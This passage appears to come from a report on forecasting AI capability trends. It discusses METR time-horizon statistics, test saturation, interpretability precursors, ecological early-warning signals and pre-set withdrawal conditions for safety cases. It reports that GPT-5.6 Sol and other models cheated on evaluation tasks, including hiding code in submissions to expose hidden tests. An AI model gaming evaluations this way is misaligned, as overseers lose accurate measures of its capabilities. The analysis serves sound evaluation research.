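Change-point tests are better at confirming a break than at warning of one. In this case the test takes two years to reach significance at the 5% level, and by then the horizon is about 14 times what the old rate predicts. A forecaster who worries only about faster growth can use a one-sided test, which halves the p-values and detects the break six months earlier.

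These tests also raise false alarms. Shuffling treats the half-years as independent, but overestimating one model raises the growth figure for its half-year and lowers the next. Trying several starting dates or indices also makes it more likely that a low probability will turn up by chance. Ho and colleagues' method for dating the 2024 change, for example, often found accelerations in artificial data that had none.

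### Misses and diverging measures

A well-calibrated 80% interval should miss one time in five. In ten independent forecasts with such intervals, two misses are normal, and five or more would happen only about 3% of the time. Forecasts from the same series overlap, though, so one surprising model can make several of them miss at once.

Before treating a missed forecast as a sign that the trend has broken, a forecaster should check which sources of uncertainty the interval included. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to estimate when AI time horizons would reach a working week, month and year. Its bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times, so they reflect the choice of models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. Such bands will miss more often than their stated confidence level implies even if the trend holds, so the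 first few misses are mostly evidence that the bands were too narrow.

The same paper fits the trend only to models released before AI coding agents took off, then compares the predictions with later models. More forecasters could copy this check. But the paper leaves out any model with a horizon above 16 hours, because METR can't measure such models reliably. If growth speeds up, this rule removes the first models to show it. Statisticians have methods for values known only to exceed a limit, so the paper could count Claude Mythos Preview as "16 hours or more" and keep some of the evidence without relying on the exact figure.

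Comparing two measures of progress is the best way to tell whether a trend has broken or one of the measures has stopped working. If METR's horizons level off while the Epoch index keeps rising, the problem is probably METR's tasks. The growth rates of the measures matter more than their levels. In early 2026, one set of horizon estimates, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, was nearly four times as high as METR's, but both series had been doubling about every five months. Agreement between measures can still be misleading, because developers train for many of the same skills that different benchmarks test, so both measures could rise while other abilities stood still.

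### When a test nears its limit

A task gives the most information about a model's horizon when the model passes it about half the time. In METR's formula, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed about 98% of its attempts at the suite's 82 shortest tasks, so those tasks help estimate its horizon about as much as six tasks that it passes half the time would.

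METR's suite has few tasks of the right difficulty for such a model. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. People had completed timed attempts at only five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

As a test nears its limit, the top of the error range moves further above the estimate, and anyone can compute the ratio from published figures. On METR's old tasks, the top of the 95% interval was about 2 times the estimate for GPT-5 and 4.4 times for Claude Opus 4.5. On the new tasks, the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR's standard method gave an estimate of 11.3 hours with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which raised the ratio again to 3.5. When METR discarded the attempts in which the model had cheated, the estimate was 71 hours and the top of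 the interval was 160 times the estimate.

Discarding attempts had this effect because it left no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information. A forecaster could have seen the scoring problem growing, since counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplied the horizon by 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and about 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR adds that the prompts in its testing software and the wording of its tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so a rise in cheating may come partly from the test. But some of GPT-5.6 Sol's methods showed considerable skill. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's hidden tests.

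A test near its limit can distort the curve in either direction. If a model passes every task, the formula gives it an infinite horizon. If a few tasks are faulty and no model can pass them, measured horizons level off even if models keep improving. Neither result shows whether real growth has changed.

Missing data points are another sign. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon. METR says it skips some models because its capacity is limited. But it also publishes only estimates it considers reliable, so as models become too capable for its tasks to measure, the strongest ones are the most likely to be missing.

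A suite can also fail gradually, as task length stops predicting whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian propose a plot that would reveal this. It has one curve for each of several task lengths, such as 15 minutes, an hour and four hours, showing the chance of success for every model in order of release. If the curves bunch together, length no longer distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that a statistical model can't detect the problem if it assumes a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of length, because that assumption forces the curves apart.

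### Signs inside the network

All of these signs come from test results. Researchers have also looked for changes inside a network that come before a change in what it can do.

The clearest early example comes from a tiny network that learned to add numbers that wrap around after 113, as hours do after 12. A network trained on some of the possible sums can memorize them quickly, fail on the rest for a long time, and then suddenly get almost all of them right. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed such a network and found that it added by turning numbers into waves and combining them. They then calculated how well the network would do using only those waves. This measure began to improve thousands of training steps before the test results did. The wave method formed between about step 1,400 and step 9,400, while the network still failed on new sums. The test results improved suddenly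 afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorized.

So the network changed gradually over a long period before the jump, which looked abrupt from outside. But Nanda and colleagues had to see the jump and work out the mechanism before they knew what to measure. Someone watching a new network for an unknown ability would not have that knowledge.

Olsson and colleagues also looked inside language models to explain why the models suddenly learn to continue repeated sequences. An induction head is a part of a network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. It relies on another part, in an earlier layer, that records which token precedes each one. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, of the 34 models studied, every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after about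 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, the models gained less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) from seeing earlier text. The gain grew as the induction heads formed, so the heads explain the jump but give no advance warning of it. Only the part in the earlier layer, which develops first, could serve as a warning, and only to someone who already knew what the two parts do together.

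Some apparent jumps come from how performance is measured or plotted, so they need no warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating emergence as a hypothesis about a particular series of models and a particular measurement, and trying other scores and prompts before accepting it. A logarithmic horizontal axis can also mislead, because an improvement that takes 10,000 steps looks gradual if it starts at step 1,000 and sudden if it starts at step 1,000,000. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) therefore looks for sudden changes on a linear axis of training steps.

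Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features, the concepts a network represents internally, from networks with billions of parameters. That is a large advance over taking apart a network that adds. But they find it unclear whether current methods are enough to catch the failures that ordinary tests miss, and they warn that models' abilities may grow further beyond what people understand about them. The September 2026 method, which combined a growing circuit with improving behaviour, still required users to name the ability first. None of this work shows an internal measure giving advance notice of a new ability in a leading commercial model.

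Outside testers also can't usually compute such internal measures, which require the model's parameters and, ideally, copies saved during training. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning text and a version without safeguards, but METR accessed both over the internet.

Researchers have mostly found these precursors by looking backwards from jumps they already knew about. Ecologists have learned that this method can make almost any signal look reliable.

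### Slowing down before a tipping point

A system approaching a sudden shift may recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. A ball nudged at random in a bowl behaves this way. It rolls back to the middle after each nudge, but takes longer to return and wanders further as the bowl becomes shallower. If the bowl becomes flat, the next nudge can send the ball away for good. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues proposed in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that signals like this might warn of sudden shifts in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate.

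Two numbers measure it. Let x be the distance from the middle, and suppose that at each step

x(next) = a·x(now) + a random nudge

where a is between 0 and 1. The correlation between successive values is a, and the variance of x is 1/(1 − a²) times the variance of a single nudge. Both rise as the bowl flattens and a approaches 1.

| a | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for a disturbance to halve | 1 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 69 |
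| Variance, in units of one nudge | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 10 | 50 |

An ecologist can look for these signs without knowing why the bowl is flattening, so the method seems well suited to regularities that nobody can explain. The ecologist calculates the correlation and the variance in a window of recent data, moves the window forward, and checks whether both keep rising.

The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), in which ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

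Most other evidence came from historical collapses, which are a biased sample, as Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated populations that could die out by chance but whose conditions never deteriorated, so there was no approaching tipping point to detect. In one set of 1,000 runs, 266 collapsed. Variance and correlation tended to rise more before those collapses than in the other runs, so anyone who studied only the collapses would have wrongly concluded that the signal worked. The rise occurs because a population has to take many steps in the same direction to escape quickly from a stable state, and such a sequence looks like slowing down.

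In a 1968 California case, a prosecutor argued that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching a description, as if that were the chance that the defendant was innocent. People can make a similar mistake with warning signals. Suppose a signal appears before 90% of trend breaks and in 20% of quiet quarters, and that one quarter in twenty ends in a break. In 1,000 quarters, the signal will appear before 45 breaks and give 190 false alarms, so it will be right only 19% of the time. A study that looked only at the breaks would find the 90% but miss the false alarms.

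Boettiger and Hastings also estimated directly whether conditions were deteriorating, using a model of how a system approaches a tipping point. This estimate raised no false alarms in any of the 266 collapses, but it requires knowing what kind of tipping point to expect.

Later tests on real systems have mostly been discouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined 18 plankton records from nine lakes, including records with no sudden shift. Only four records showed a shift of the kind the theory describes. Even when the data were prepared in the way that most favoured the indicators, most indicators did no better than chance. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found simple ecological models in which the usual signals do not appear before a collapse.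 In finance, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability rose before every known crash, but also rose strongly seven times when no crash followed.

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) compares warning signals by plotting the share of real events each one detects against the share of uneventful cases in which it gives a false alarm. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen failing case gives a stronger signal than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ten beehives, five of which were infested with mites and later collapsed. With temperature readings every 20 minutes, the area was 0.53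 for variance and 0.38 for correlation. Average temperature did best, at 0.66. All ten hives had a detectable change point, generally around mid-October, because healthy colonies also cool in autumn.

Proverbio and colleagues separate three questions that apply equally to AI trends: whether the system can have the kind of transition that produces a warning signal, whether the available data can reveal that signal, and whether seeing the signal improves a prediction. In their simulations, the signals took about 1,600 days of frequent readings to become clear, longer than the colony's seasons allow. By comparison, METR's trend includes only a few dozen models over seven years.

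The comparison with AI also fails at a more basic level, because AI progress may be unable to produce the signal. Critical slowing down needs a system that returns to its usual state after a disturbance. In the random walk that Farmer and Lafond fitted to technology costs, disturbances never fade, so the correlation a is already 1. If AI progress works like that, with each breakthrough improving all later models, the correlation is always at its maximum and the warning sign is always present. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals without ever having a transition. A recent review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, recommends using such signals to suggest hypotheses, but for AI trends they may not be useful even for that.

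### What came before the known breaks

Few regularities in this area have clearly broken, but those that have can be compared.

| Break | Event | Sign beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| End of Dennard scaling, about 2004 | Regularity failed | Engineers could see that voltages would soon be too low to reduce further |
| 2020 rule for model size | Fit was wrong | Its own formulas contradicted each other at large scale |
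| Faster growth from 2024 | Regularity failed | None in the scores |
| METR's tasks, 2026 | Instrument failed | Wider error ranges, and a growing gap between ways of scoring |

The measuring instrument gave the most warning. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, about three months before it posted a warning on its page and four months before the unusable result for GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, the signs before the end of Dennard scaling and the revision of the 2020 rule came from theory or from checking formulas against each other, so only someone who knew the conditions for a regularity, or who compared its parts, would have noticed them.

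This table includes only breaks that happened, which is the fault Boettiger and Hastings describe, so it should also list false alarms. An S-curve fitted to METR's data put the start of a slowdown in June 2025, shortly before horizons grew faster than ever. OpenAI's horizons then slipped slightly between December 2025 and March 2026, which looks like a plateau to anyone following only OpenAI, but the horizons of Anthropic's models more than doubled over a similar period.

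The faster growth from 2024 is the most dangerous break for a safety argument, and no test score signalled it beforehand. Nobody should therefore rely on seeing a warning sign in time, and a developer has to decide in advance how to respond once a break has begun.

### Fixing the condition for withdrawal in advance

After a surprising result, people who want to keep relying on a trend can nearly always find a reason to do so. They can call the result an outlier, change the starting date, or add a second S-curve. The developer can guard against this by writing down, before the measurement, which result would end its reliance on the trend and what it will do if that result occurs.

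METR's November 2025 argument about OpenAI's models shows what this might involve. METR's upper bound for April 2026 comes to nearly 19 hours on its newer tasks. METR did not set formal conditions for withdrawing the argument, but it could have used these:

1. An OpenAI model exceeds 16 hours under whichever way of scoring gives the higher figure.
2. Two reasonable ways of scoring the same model differ by more than a factor of two.
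3. METR can't produce an estimate it is willing to stand behind.
4. The six months end.

The first condition uses 16 hours rather than 19 because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. GPT-5.4 would have met the second condition in spring 2026, because counting its cheating as success more than doubled its horizon. It would still have stayed under the limit in the first. The third condition matters because a failed measurement is easy to dismiss as uninformative. In June, METR partly filled the gap left by a failed measurement with the long-term trend, which the measurement was supposed to check.

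How strict a condition should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* uses a simple rule that raises an alarm when an indicator leaves the 95% range of its own history. Suppose instead that only unusually high results matter and that each model has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit by luck. Over ten models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Requiring two high results in a row cuts that to about 2%, but delays the alarm until the next model. If a new model arrives every three months and horizons also double every three months, the horizon doubles again during that delay.

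A developer can avoid choosing between these by using each to trigger a different action. One result above the limit could require an immediate new round of tests and a halt to new decisions based on the trend. A second could end the safety case. In the earlier example, 19% of alarms were right, so acting on one is worthwhile if missing a real break would be more than about five times as bad as responding to an alarm. An extra round of tests is easily worthwhile if a missed break could lead to loss of control over an AI system.

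The withdrawal condition should also depend on figures that outsiders can see. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. If a withdrawal condition uses such information, the developer could meet it without outsiders finding out.
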